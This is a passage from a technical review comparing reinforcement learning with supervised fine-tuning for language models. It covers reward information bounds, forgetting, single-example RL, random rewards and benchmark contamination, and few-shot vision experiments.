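Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity gives about another, and $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a value. A pass-or-fail result has an entropy of at most one bit, however long the answer is. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million weights, more than enough to store that much information.

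The article uses the total loss over the first epoch of SFT as an upper bound on the bits needed to memorize the dataset. Typical text has a loss of about one bit per token, so one hundred solutions of 3,000 tokens each could require up to 300,000 bits.

A tighter limit applies when RL keeps returning to the same problems. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post replying to Schulman, works through a toy task in which the correct answer is one of $V$ symbols. A group of $K$ rollouts can contain at most $K$ different final answers, of which at most one is correct, so the rewards have $K+1$ possible patterns and carry at most $\log_2(K+1)$ bits. For eight rollouts this is 3.2 bits, not eight. If all $V$ answers are equally likely and the group contains $M$ different ones, the exact amount is

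$$I = \log_2 V - \frac{V-M}{V}\log_2(V-M).$$

For an integer from 0 to 999 and eight different guesses, this gives only 0.09 bits, because all eight are probably wrong and ruling them out leaves 992 possibilities. The formula reaches its maximum of $\log_2 1000$, about 10 bits, once the model has tried every answer, and more epochs can't extract anything further from the label. One hundred such labels contain just under 1,000 bits, while memorizing the solutions might take 300,000.

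Several researchers objected to the contrast between one bit and thousands. *sft v rl* summarizes Ahmad Beirami's point that if a random attempt succeeds with probability $\alpha$, a correct demonstration carries $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits about what counts as correct. At one success in a thousand, this is about 10 bits, the same as the integer label. The rest of a long demonstration specifies one of many ways to write a correct answer, which SFT can memorize without getting better at the task. Susan Zhang objected that the one-bit limit comes from scoring whole answers as pass or fail. An RL method that scored each of $T$ tokens separately could supply up to $T$ bits.

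*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also uses bit counts to criticize RL. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative blog post, replies that RL's few bits all concern success at the task, while most of what SFT learns from each token has little to do with that success. On this view, RL works only when the starting model is already close to solving the task, because then a few bits are enough.

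The best experimental support comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 7,500 school mathematics problems through an adapter with only 13 trainable parameters. RL raised accuracy on new problems from 76% to 91%, while SFT raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. The 13 parameters occupy 26 bytes (208 bits), far too few to store thousands of answers, so the gain from RL can't have come from memorizing them. At these sizes, SFT barely improved accuracy even on the training problems. The paper notes that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems, in which case RL needed only to bring out an existing skill. The results show that RL needs to store very little, but the runs lasted three epochs, so they don't show how long RL can keep reusing a dataset.

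The argument is weaker for a small dataset. A model needs only ten bits to memorize an integer answer, and an ordinary adapter can store the answers to many thousands of problems. The limit prevents a model from memorizing long texts through the reward, but the model can still memorize every label. Random variation in the sampled answers also changes the weights, even though it contains no information about the labels.

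### On-policy updates stay close to the starting model

The fourth explanation concerns which solution training reaches. Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Because cautious settings usually cause less forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. As RL improved on a new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, whereas SFT's gains came with substantial losses on those benchmarks, most sharply in the mathematics runs.

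They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the average KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

Much of the case rests on a toy experiment small enough to train to completion. A network had to label images of handwritten digits with any even digit if the image showed an even one, and any odd digit otherwise, so 2 was a correct label for an image of a 4. RL accepted any correct label, while SFT prescribed one arbitrary pattern of correct labels. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify beforehand. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted both methods and accounted for 96% of the variation ($R^2$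 = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved reached an $R^2$ of only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language-model experiments, the KL curve had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

In the toy task, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's original behaviour. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot less than one trained with RL. RL's advantage over ordinary SFT in this setting therefore came from the solution it reached.

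A small example shows why RL tends to find nearby solutions. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with 0.1 and C with 0.4, and that A and B are both correct. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct answers gives A about 83% of the time and B 17%. The KL divergence from the original probabilities to these is $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$ nats, and no other distribution over correct answers is closer. If an SFT dataset contains only B, fitting it fully moves the model by $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$ nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest correct solution under certain conditions, including that the possible models form a convex set, which is generally not true of neural networks. The proof also uses the opposite direction of KL divergence from the one that best predicts forgetting, though both directions predicted it well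 in the toy task.

SFT and RL also differ in how often they train on tokens the model considers unlikely. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared SFT data with a model's own samples and found that the SFT data contained many tokens that contradicted the model's confident predictions. If a target token has probability 0.01, the SFT loss pushes it up almost as strongly as possible, and does so again in the next epoch. In RL, the model would sample that token only about once in a hundred tries. Reducing the influence of these conflicting tokens in SFT preserved much more of the model's general ability.

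Distance from the starting model only partly predicts forgetting, however. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, SFT on another model's answers moved it further than SFT on its own initial answers (48.4 against 39.3) but caused less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6). *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which three methods moved a model almost equally far by a different measure of distance. SFT kept 83% of earlier performance, another method kept 95%, and RL kept almost all of it, though RL also improved the target score by only 2.4 points.

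### On-policy sampling, negative examples or a KL penalty?

Unlike SFT, GRPO samples on-policy, uses wrong answers as negative examples and often applies a KL penalty. Any of these might limit forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues separated the first two on the chemistry task. They compared GRPO with a variant that samples from the current model but learns only from correct answers, and SFT with SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The variant behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. Retention therefore depended on whether the answers came from the current model, and hardly at all on whether training included incorrect ones.

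Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models and three target tasks. One of their comparisons used plain REINFORCE, where wrong answers get a reward of 0 and so contribute nothing to the update. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in percentage points. A negative loss means other abilities improved slightly.

| Target task | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
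|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Models trained with REINFORCE forgot nearly as little as those trained with GRPO, but they learned far less on the arithmetic puzzles. Comparing answers within a group, which includes making the wrong ones less likely, seems to help learning more than it helps retention. Jiang and colleagues likewise cite work in which only penalizing wrong answers often matched or exceeded standard RL on reasoning.

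The answers don't have to be completely new at every step. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers that the starting model had generated once, the model forgot a lot. When the model being trained generated a new set at the start of each epoch, SFT reached similar target accuracy with little or no forgetting.

The KL penalty contributed less to retention. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without it, and Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. In the seven-task sequence, Lai and colleagues got an average accuracy of 59.5% without the penalty and 60.0% with it. But on the last three tasks, training without it became unstable and needed several restarts from earlier checkpoints. The final model also did much worse on a test of whether models describe objects that aren't in an image. When it reasoned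 before answering, it scored 74.2%, compared with 88.5% with the penalty. For long training, this instability may matter more than the half-point difference in accuracy.

A KL penalty does not guarantee stability either. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), standard RL on mathematics collapsed at learning rates of 0.000003 and 0.000006, and adding the penalty did not consistently prevent this. Replay, which brings earlier successes back into training, kept the runs stable. Replay can help partly because on-policy training can protect only behaviour that the model still produces. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour, that once the old behaviour becomes rare, a batch may contain no examples of it. If it makes up 1% of outputs, a batch of 32 samples misses it 72% of the time.

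Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) provide the strongest evidence against giving on-policy sampling most of the credit, in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities, because it let them change who wrote the training answers and nothing else. Their main students had 1 billion parameters and trained for 150 steps on medical, scientific or arithmetic problems. At the lower of two learning rates, scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, regardless of who wrote the answers. At a rate five times higher, the scores fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a wider sweep of learning rates on the arithmetic task, training on the teacher's answers usually caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's own.

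Some comparisons of SFT and RL are hard to interpret because the two methods used different learning rates. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for GRPO, so part of the difference they found may come from step size. Step size can't easily explain all the results, though. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the settings of both methods, and when Chen and colleagues lowered the SFT learning rate, the model forgot less but fell short of the target accuracy even after ten epochs. Distillation is also an easier case than ordinary SFT, because the teacher gives probabilities for every possible next token, including reasonable alternatives to the one it generated.

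*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the loss function also matters. Ordinary SFT steadily damaged instruction following, even when the training answers were corrected versions of the model's own answers and stayed close to them. A loss that scored the same kind of answers relative to a frozen copy of the starting model avoided this damage without negative examples. On-policy sampling is probably the main reason RL forgets less than ordinary SFT, but a low learning rate or a different loss can achieve much of the same effect.

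### Less forgetting does not mean less overfitting

Nearly all these experiments measure abilities the model had before training. Overfitting a small dataset is a different failure from losing those abilities. Staying close to the starting model might reduce overfitting indirectly, since new problems also draw on general abilities, but it doesn't force the model to learn something that transfers.

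Suppose a model solves a training problem in 30% of its attempts. Keeping only its correct answers raises this to 100% and moves the model $\ln(1/0.3) \approx 1.2$ nats from its starting point on that prompt. The distance is the same whether the model has learned a method that works elsewhere or has memorized this one result. So we can't use KL divergence on the training prompts to distinguish the two, and the proof that RL finds the closest solution doesn't establish which one RL will find.

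The forgetting studies also offer little direct evidence about heavy repetition. Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 to 13,000 examples, usually for two epochs. In the business-task experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, SFT on datasets of about that size was only just reaching its lowest validation loss after two epochs. Yet the SFT models in *Retaining by Doing* had already lost up to 38.5 points on other tasks, so severe forgetting can occur well before overfitting would normally show. Experiments with a single training problem provide the most extreme test of whether RL also holds up over hundreds of passes.

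## How much can reinforcement learning get from a single example?

RL on one mathematics problem can roughly double a small model's average benchmark score and hold it there for more than a thousand rounds of training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics. Training on a single problem is about the most extreme form of dataset repetition, so the result is good evidence that RL can stay stable when data is repeated. It is weaker evidence that RL taught the model any mathematics, because most of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers in the expected form.

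### Two thousand steps on one problem

In the problem the team studied most closely, the wind's pressure on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed, and the model has to calculate a wind speed from one earlier measurement. The team filled each batch with 128 copies of this problem and sampled eight answers per copy, so each step produced 1,024 rollouts, followed by eight weight updates. The training loss combined the GRPO policy loss, which uses a pass-or-fail reward for the final answer, with a weak KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability over more tokens.

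For comparison, they trained the same model on a geometry problem, on the two problems together, and on a set of 1,209 problems that contained both.

| Training set | MATH500 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Algebra problem (the sail) | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Geometry problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both problems | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and the other five benchmarks are also mathematical. The scores after training are slightly inflated, because the team saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the one with the highest average on these same benchmarks. This applies equally to training on the large set and on single problems. The team also used more than one example to choose the sail problem. They first trained the model on all 1,209 problems, then ranked the problems by how much the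 model's success rate on each had varied.

The label for the sail problem, 12.8 miles per hour, is slightly wrong, since the correct value rounds to 12.7. Before training, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 and only 6.3% were 12.8, so to earn the reward consistently it had to learn to answer 12.8. It did so before step 100, when training accuracy levelled off near 100%. The model memorized a short label, yet its scores on other problems rose.

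Test scores kept rising after accuracy on the single training problem had levelled off, an effect Wang and colleagues call post-saturation generalization. With the sail problem, the six-benchmark average gained another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. This late gain was modest, since about four fifths of the total improvement had arrived by step 100. With the geometry problem, the average gained 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By contrast, in the run on 1,209 problems, test scores hardly improved after step 1,000, although training accuracy had still not levelled off at step 2,000.

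The entropy bonus keeps the model from solving its only problem every time, so it can keep learning even though all-correct groups produce no update. If 99.9% of answers are correct and each copy of the prompt forms its own group of eight, about one of the 128 groups contains a mistake at each step, and that wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65. The policy gradient in these runs did stay above zero long after step 100.

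After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts, the model's answers to the sail problem deteriorated. By step 1,860, they mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of meaningless text in several languages. Answers to test problems remained readable, and MATH500 accuracy at that step was 74.0%, the highest of the run. In the geometry run, the same deterioration occurred after about 1,800 steps.

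Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, although RL, unlike SFT, gives the model no fixed text to memorize. It probably happens because the reward depends only on the final number, while the entropy bonus encourages variety in everything before it. Only the weak KL penalty discourages nonsense before the model reaches 12.8. It is less clear why the damage stayed confined to the training prompt.

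### Which part of the training does the work?

The team removed parts of the loss one at a time, then changed the label, to find out what drives the improvement. Every run trained on the sail problem, and the scores below are each run's best on MATH500.

| Training signal | Label | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy loss only | 12.8 | 71.8 |
| Policy loss, weight decay and KL penalty | 12.8 | 70.8 |
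| The same plus the entropy bonus | 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Policy loss and entropy bonus only | 12.8 | 75.6 |
| Entropy bonus only | not used | 63.4 |
| Full loss | 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Full loss | 4 | 57.0 |
| Full loss | a huge number the model never guessed | 64.4 |

The policy loss alone accounts for nearly all of the gain. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, makes no visible difference. This distinguishes the result from "grokking", which depends strongly on weight decay. In grokking, a small network memorizes its training data and much later suddenly starts to generalize. Differences of about a point in the table mean little, since the full loss scored 74.8% here and 74.0% in another of the paper's comparisons.

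The entropy bonus has more effect on how long the improvement lasts. Without it, test scores made little progress after step 150, soon after training accuracy levelled off. Adding it raised the six-benchmark average by 2.3 points, and sampling the rollouts at a higher temperature, which makes them more random, added another 0.8. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the bonus pushes the model to try new ways of answering, while the solved problem keeps this exploration in check because the reward penalizes attempts that get it wrong. They don't test this directly.

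The last four rows make it harder to believe that the model was learning mathematics from the sail example. Training on an entropy bonus alone, with no reward, raised MATH500 accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4% within 20 steps. The effect is brief, because further training soon makes the output random and accuracy falls to zero. It is also narrower, with the six-benchmark average reaching only 25.0%. Still, more than two thirds of the MATH500 gain required no feedback on whether answers were right.

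Rewarding the answer 4, which is plainly wrong but which the untrained model sometimes gave, still produced a score of 57.0%, 21 points above the starting score. This was about 7 points below the run whose label the model never guessed, so learning a false answer did some harm. Which answer is rewarded therefore matters, but much of the improvement doesn't depend on it.

### How much of the gain is format?

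The evaluation requires the final answer to be in a LaTeX box. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced a box in about 60% of its MATH500 answers, and up to 40% of its answers ended in repetition. After 60 steps on the sail problem, 97% contained a box and accuracy had reached 69.8%. By then, the model had made roughly nine tenths of its eventual MATH500 gain.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect by training on the same problem with a format reward, which gives 1 for any answer the grader can read, right or wrong. The trained model scored 65.4% on MATH500 and averaged 29.2% across the six benchmarks. Learning the format could therefore account for about 80% of the MATH500 gain and two thirds of the average gain. Rewarding the correct answer added 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 on average.

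Failing to box a correct answer accounts for few of the untrained model's errors. When a second language model judged the outputs and ignored the box, accuracy was 35.8%, almost the same as before. Many outputs contained no correct answer anywhere, presumably because the model began repeating itself before it reached one. "Format correction" here therefore includes learning to finish a solution, which is useful but doesn't teach the model new mathematics.

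The extra 5.8 points seem to depend on what the problem requires. Training on only its last step, finding the cube root of 2,048, produced an average of 30.0%, barely better than the result with a format reward. The full problem also involves setting up an equation and finding a constant, and may leave more room for different lines of reasoning.

The size of the improvement also depends on how well the untrained model performs in a fair evaluation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RL papers, including this one, and found that most had reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's official releases or in standardized evaluations. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could recover much of the difference without any training. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) cites one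 such evaluation, which put the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model at 25.0% on the six benchmarks rather than 17.6%. Against that baseline, training on the sail problem added about 10 points instead of 17, though the comparison is rough because the settings differ.

### Random rewards and remembered benchmarks

Incorrect or random rewards can also produce much of the gain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, for 300 steps with rewards of decreasing quality. Correct labels for a large problem set added 29.1 points, and RL on one correctly labelled problem added 26.0. Deliberately incorrect labels added 24.1, and rewards assigned by a coin flip added 21.4. On this model and benchmark, the single example added only 4.6 points more than random rewards.

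Random rewards can change a model systematically because of the clipping in GRPO. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability would cancel on average. But once the probability has fallen more than 20% below its value at sampling, clipping removes further downward pushes and leaves the upward ones. Once it has risen more than 20%, clipping does the reverse. A token sampled at probability 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6. For a token sampled at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit applies. The average push on such a token is therefore upward, which strengthens what the model already tends to do.

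In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency is writing Python code in its solutions, although it can't run the code. It wrote code in 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% afterwards, and answers with code were more often right. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably raised accuracy, which rose or fell by chance from run to run. The one-problem runs also made several updates per round, so clipping could have operated there too, but the ablations don't isolate its effect.

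Benchmark contamination is another possible explanation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen models, Qwen's completion rate was zero. Qwen had evidently seen many MATH-500 problems in pretraining, probably with solutions, so strengthening its existing tendencies could bring back remembered answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis.

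Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained on 700 of them. The answers were long decimals, so the team rewarded closeness to the right answer rather than marking each one pass or fail. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it scored above the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. Long arithmetic is a narrow test, but it shows that correct rewards matter when the model can't rely on memory.

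However, contamination can't account for the whole one-problem result. One of the six benchmarks, Minerva Math, has 272 university science problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of only one when given the first 60%. Yet RL on the sail problem raised the model's Minerva score from 11.0% to 27.9%. This gain probably doesn't come from recalling test problems, though much of it may come from better-finished answers.

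Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, lists clipping, contamination and the general strength of the model as competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. The evidence for model strength is that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. The review leaves the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, and that entropy can stabilize training but can't replace an informative reward. This would fit the entropy-only run, which gained quickly and then broke down.

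### Other problems and other models

Problems other than the sail one also work as the single training example. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 14 different problems, and 12 of them raised its best MATH500 score by between 28 and 38 points. The other two helped less. A problem with a wrong label added 18 points, and one so hard that the model almost never earned a reward added 9. The subject of the training problem poorly predicted which subjects improved.

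The two best-known runs, which trained on the sail problem and the geometry problem, kept improving for longer than is typical. Of the 12 successful problems, only these two gave their highest MATH500 score after step 1,200. Half peaked by step 580, one of them at step 20. An early peak doesn't mean that training then collapsed.

Results also vary widely between models. The table gives six-benchmark averages for GRPO on the sail problem and on the set of 1,209.

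| Starting model | Untrained (%) | One problem (%) | 1,209 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct is a version of the main model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. It started at 35.6%, slightly above where the main model ended after RL on the sail problem, and gained only 1.5 points. We would expect this if RL on one problem mostly provides what instruction training already had. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also gained 1.5 points, but training on the large set did little better, so the use of a single example doesn't alone explain the small gain. The team had also picked the sail problem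 using Qwen's training history. When Shao and colleagues repeated one-problem RL on ten models, it consistently improved the Qwen models but often didn't improve Llama or OLMo, an openly documented family from the Allen Institute for AI.

Like the gains, stability depended on the model. Llama's scores began to decline before step 200 on almost every training set. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model's answers, began to decline after about 100 steps on one problem but kept improving for longer on four or sixteen. Both of these models and Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained stably for more steps on the full set than on the smallest ones. The main Qwen runs show that RL on a single example can continue for a very long time without lowering test scores, but using RL doesn't guarantee this.

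Training on a second problem may help. In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one problem that it solved in about one attempt out of eight and another that it failed in about one attempt out of eight. A lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 and a lone failure gets −2.65, so the pair supplies strong examples of both what to do and what to avoid. Neither problem is likely to give eight identical rewards at the start of training.

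The method also gives wrong answers a negative score instead of 0, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this change almost exactly. So any benefit must come almost entirely from the choice of problems.

After training on the pair, the model had a 22.2% chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem at least once in eight attempts, compared with 16.8% after GRPO on two problems chosen for their variable success rates. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and Pang and colleagues took their hard training problem from it. If that problem stayed in the test, learning it could account for up to 3.3 of the 5.4 points. On AMC 2023, another contest set, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rose from 94.0% to 97.0%. These results suggest that it is sensible to choose very small training sets by difficulty, but they are too small to show how much difficulty matters.

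### Supervised training on one problem

SFT can also work from a single problem if other models write enough text about it. Wang, Nie and colleagues used the same sail problem in two ways. For ordinary SFT, they collected 600 correct solutions from seven proprietary models. For critique fine-tuning, ten open models attempted the problem ten times each, and the seven proprietary models wrote a critique of every attempt. Filtering left 600 critiques. The trained model received the problem and an attempted solution and learned to produce the critique. Both methods used the usual SFT loss.

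The table shows their six-benchmark averages. The untrained scores for some models differ from those above because the evaluation differs.

| Model | Untrained (%) | SFT, one problem (%) | SFT, 40,900 examples (%) | RL, one problem (%) | Critiques, one problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
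| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | not tested | 36.0 |

Ordinary SFT on one problem lowered every model's score by 2 to 4 points, even though the team kept the checkpoint that scored best on 500 validation problems. SFT on 40,900 different examples did little better and also lowered two of the four scores, so something other than overfitting to a repeated problem must have held SFT back, perhaps a poor match between the target solutions and the way the models solve problems. On three logic tasks from another benchmark, SFT on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average slightly, from 10.5% to between 10.6% and 13.7%. Training on critiques raised it to between 20.4% and 26.4%.

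Critique training roughly matched RL with far less GPU time, taking about 5 hours on Qwen2.5-Math-7B compared with more than 120 for RL. The RL scores come from the earlier one-problem study rather than new runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the comparison uses that study's PPO score, which is 1.0 point higher than the critique training score. GRPO had reached 35.0% in the same study, 2.2 points higher than critique training.

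Training on critiques provided far more information than RL did. The critiques of the sail problem average 614 tokens, so 600 of them contain about 370,000 tokens written by much stronger models, whereas RL received one number. Variety in the attempts also helped. When all 100 came from a single model, the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 42.2% to about 38%. But the critiques didn't have to be reliable. The example that Wang, Nie and colleagues print in full calls a wind speed of 12 correct and supports it with false arithmetic. They also report mixed results on models that already reason well, which suggests that critiques, like RL on one problem, mainly help models that don't yet use abilities they already have.

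When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 22.4% to 37.4% without any training, compared with 40.2% after RL. This is further evidence that the model already had most of the ability that RL seemed to give it. The smaller model gained less from the prompt, reaching 25.5%, compared with 35.0% after RL. To show that a single problem can teach a new skill, an experiment would need unseen test problems and a starting model that already finishes its answers properly. The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to meeting the first requirement, but it used 700 training problems.

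## Which method does better when both get the same few examples?

RL usually scores higher than SFT when both train on the same few labelled examples, but its lead depends heavily on how researchers set up SFT. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, compared the two methods on image classification and found RL 26 points ahead with four labelled images per class. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, used the same model and images but ran SFT with LoRA, and the gap shrank to 3 points. In quantum field theory, Woodward and colleagues found that SFT scored higher on new problems similar to the training ones, while RL scored higher on problems from other sources.

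The table gives each result next to the untrained model's score. Classification and physics scores are percentages of correct answers. Detection scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a model finds more of the objects and assigns higher confidence scores to its correct boxes than to its wrong ones. In grounding, the model must find the object a question refers to, and the score is the average overlap between its box and the correct one.

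| Study | Task | Model | Labelled examples | Training length | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Classification, four datasets | Qwen2-VL-2B | 1 per class | not stated | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
| | | | 2 per class | not stated | 56.0 | 58.8 | 83.5 |
| | | | 4 per class | not stated | 56.0 | 55.6 | 81.9 |
| | | | 8 per class | not stated | 56.0 | 60.3 | 85.1 |
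| | | | 16 per class | not stated | 56.0 | 64.0 | 85.3 |
| | Detection, eight common categories | Qwen2-VL-2B | 1 per class | 200 steps | 19.6 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| | | | 4 per class | 200 steps | 19.6 | 25.2 | 40.6 |
| | | | 16 per class | 200 steps | 19.6 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| | | Qwen2-VL-7B | 4 per class | 200 steps | 43.0 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
| | Detection, six rare categories | Qwen2-VL-2B | up to 10 per class | 200 steps | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 |
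| | Grounding | Qwen2-VL-2B | 239 images | 500 steps | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| | | Qwen2-VL-7B | 239 images | 500 steps | 40.4 | 39.1 | 43.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Classification, same four datasets, LoRA | Qwen2-VL-2B | 4 per class | up to 200 steps | 56.0 | 80.2 | 82.9 |
| Woodward and colleagues | Physics, problems like the training set | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | about 1,000 problems | SFT 5 epochs, RL 2,200 steps | 39.4 | 58.4 | 54.1 |
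| | Physics, problems from research papers | same | same | same | 19.1 | 19.5 | 25.0 |

### One to sixteen images per class

The four classification datasets cover 102 kinds of flower, 37 breeds of cat and dog, 100 aircraft variants and 196 car models, so one image per class gives between 37 and 196 training images per dataset. In RL, the model wrote reasoning followed by a class name, and received one reward for the right name and another for correct formatting. In SFT, it was trained to imitate only the class name.

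With one image per class, RL raised average accuracy by 24.3 points, while SFT lowered it by 4.3. SFT was still just below the untrained model with four images per class. It moved above it with eight and sixteen, but still scored well below RL with one image per class.

The effect of SFT varied widely between datasets. With one image per class, SFT raised accuracy on aircraft from 45.9% to 65.3%, but lowered it on pets from 66.4% to 54.7% and on cars from 56.8% to 30.0%. If the cars dataset is excluded, average accuracy is 55.7% for the untrained model, 58.9% for SFT and 75.8% for RL. RL's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the cars dataset, but the finding that SFT lowered average accuracy with one image per class does.

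SFT accuracy also moved erratically as the data grew. On pets it fell from 65.6% with two images per class to 55.5% with four. More correctly labelled images should not make a classifier ten points worse, so scores probably varied a lot by chance, either between runs or with the images drawn. Liu and colleagues report one score per setting, so readers can't tell how much. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points between the two methods at every data size.

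*Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the work, reports the same classification scores for one, four and eight images per class and adds a comparison with older few-shot methods built on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. With four images per class, the best of these methods averaged 72.3%, compared with 81.9% for RL. That method was well ahead of RL on flowers (91.3% against 71.4%) and pets (93.2% against 86.1%), but far behind on cars and especially on aircraft, where it scored 32.8%, below even the untrained Qwen model's 45.9%.

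### Drawing boxes around objects

Both methods improved object detection. Liu and colleagues trained a model with each method for 200 steps on eight common categories, such as buses and cats. With one image per category, the model saw each of the eight training images at least 25 times. SFT left the score unchanged with one image per category, but the score rose steadily as images were added, reaching 31.3 with sixteen per category. RL reached 33.6 with one image per category and 47.4 with eight, and did not improve with more images.

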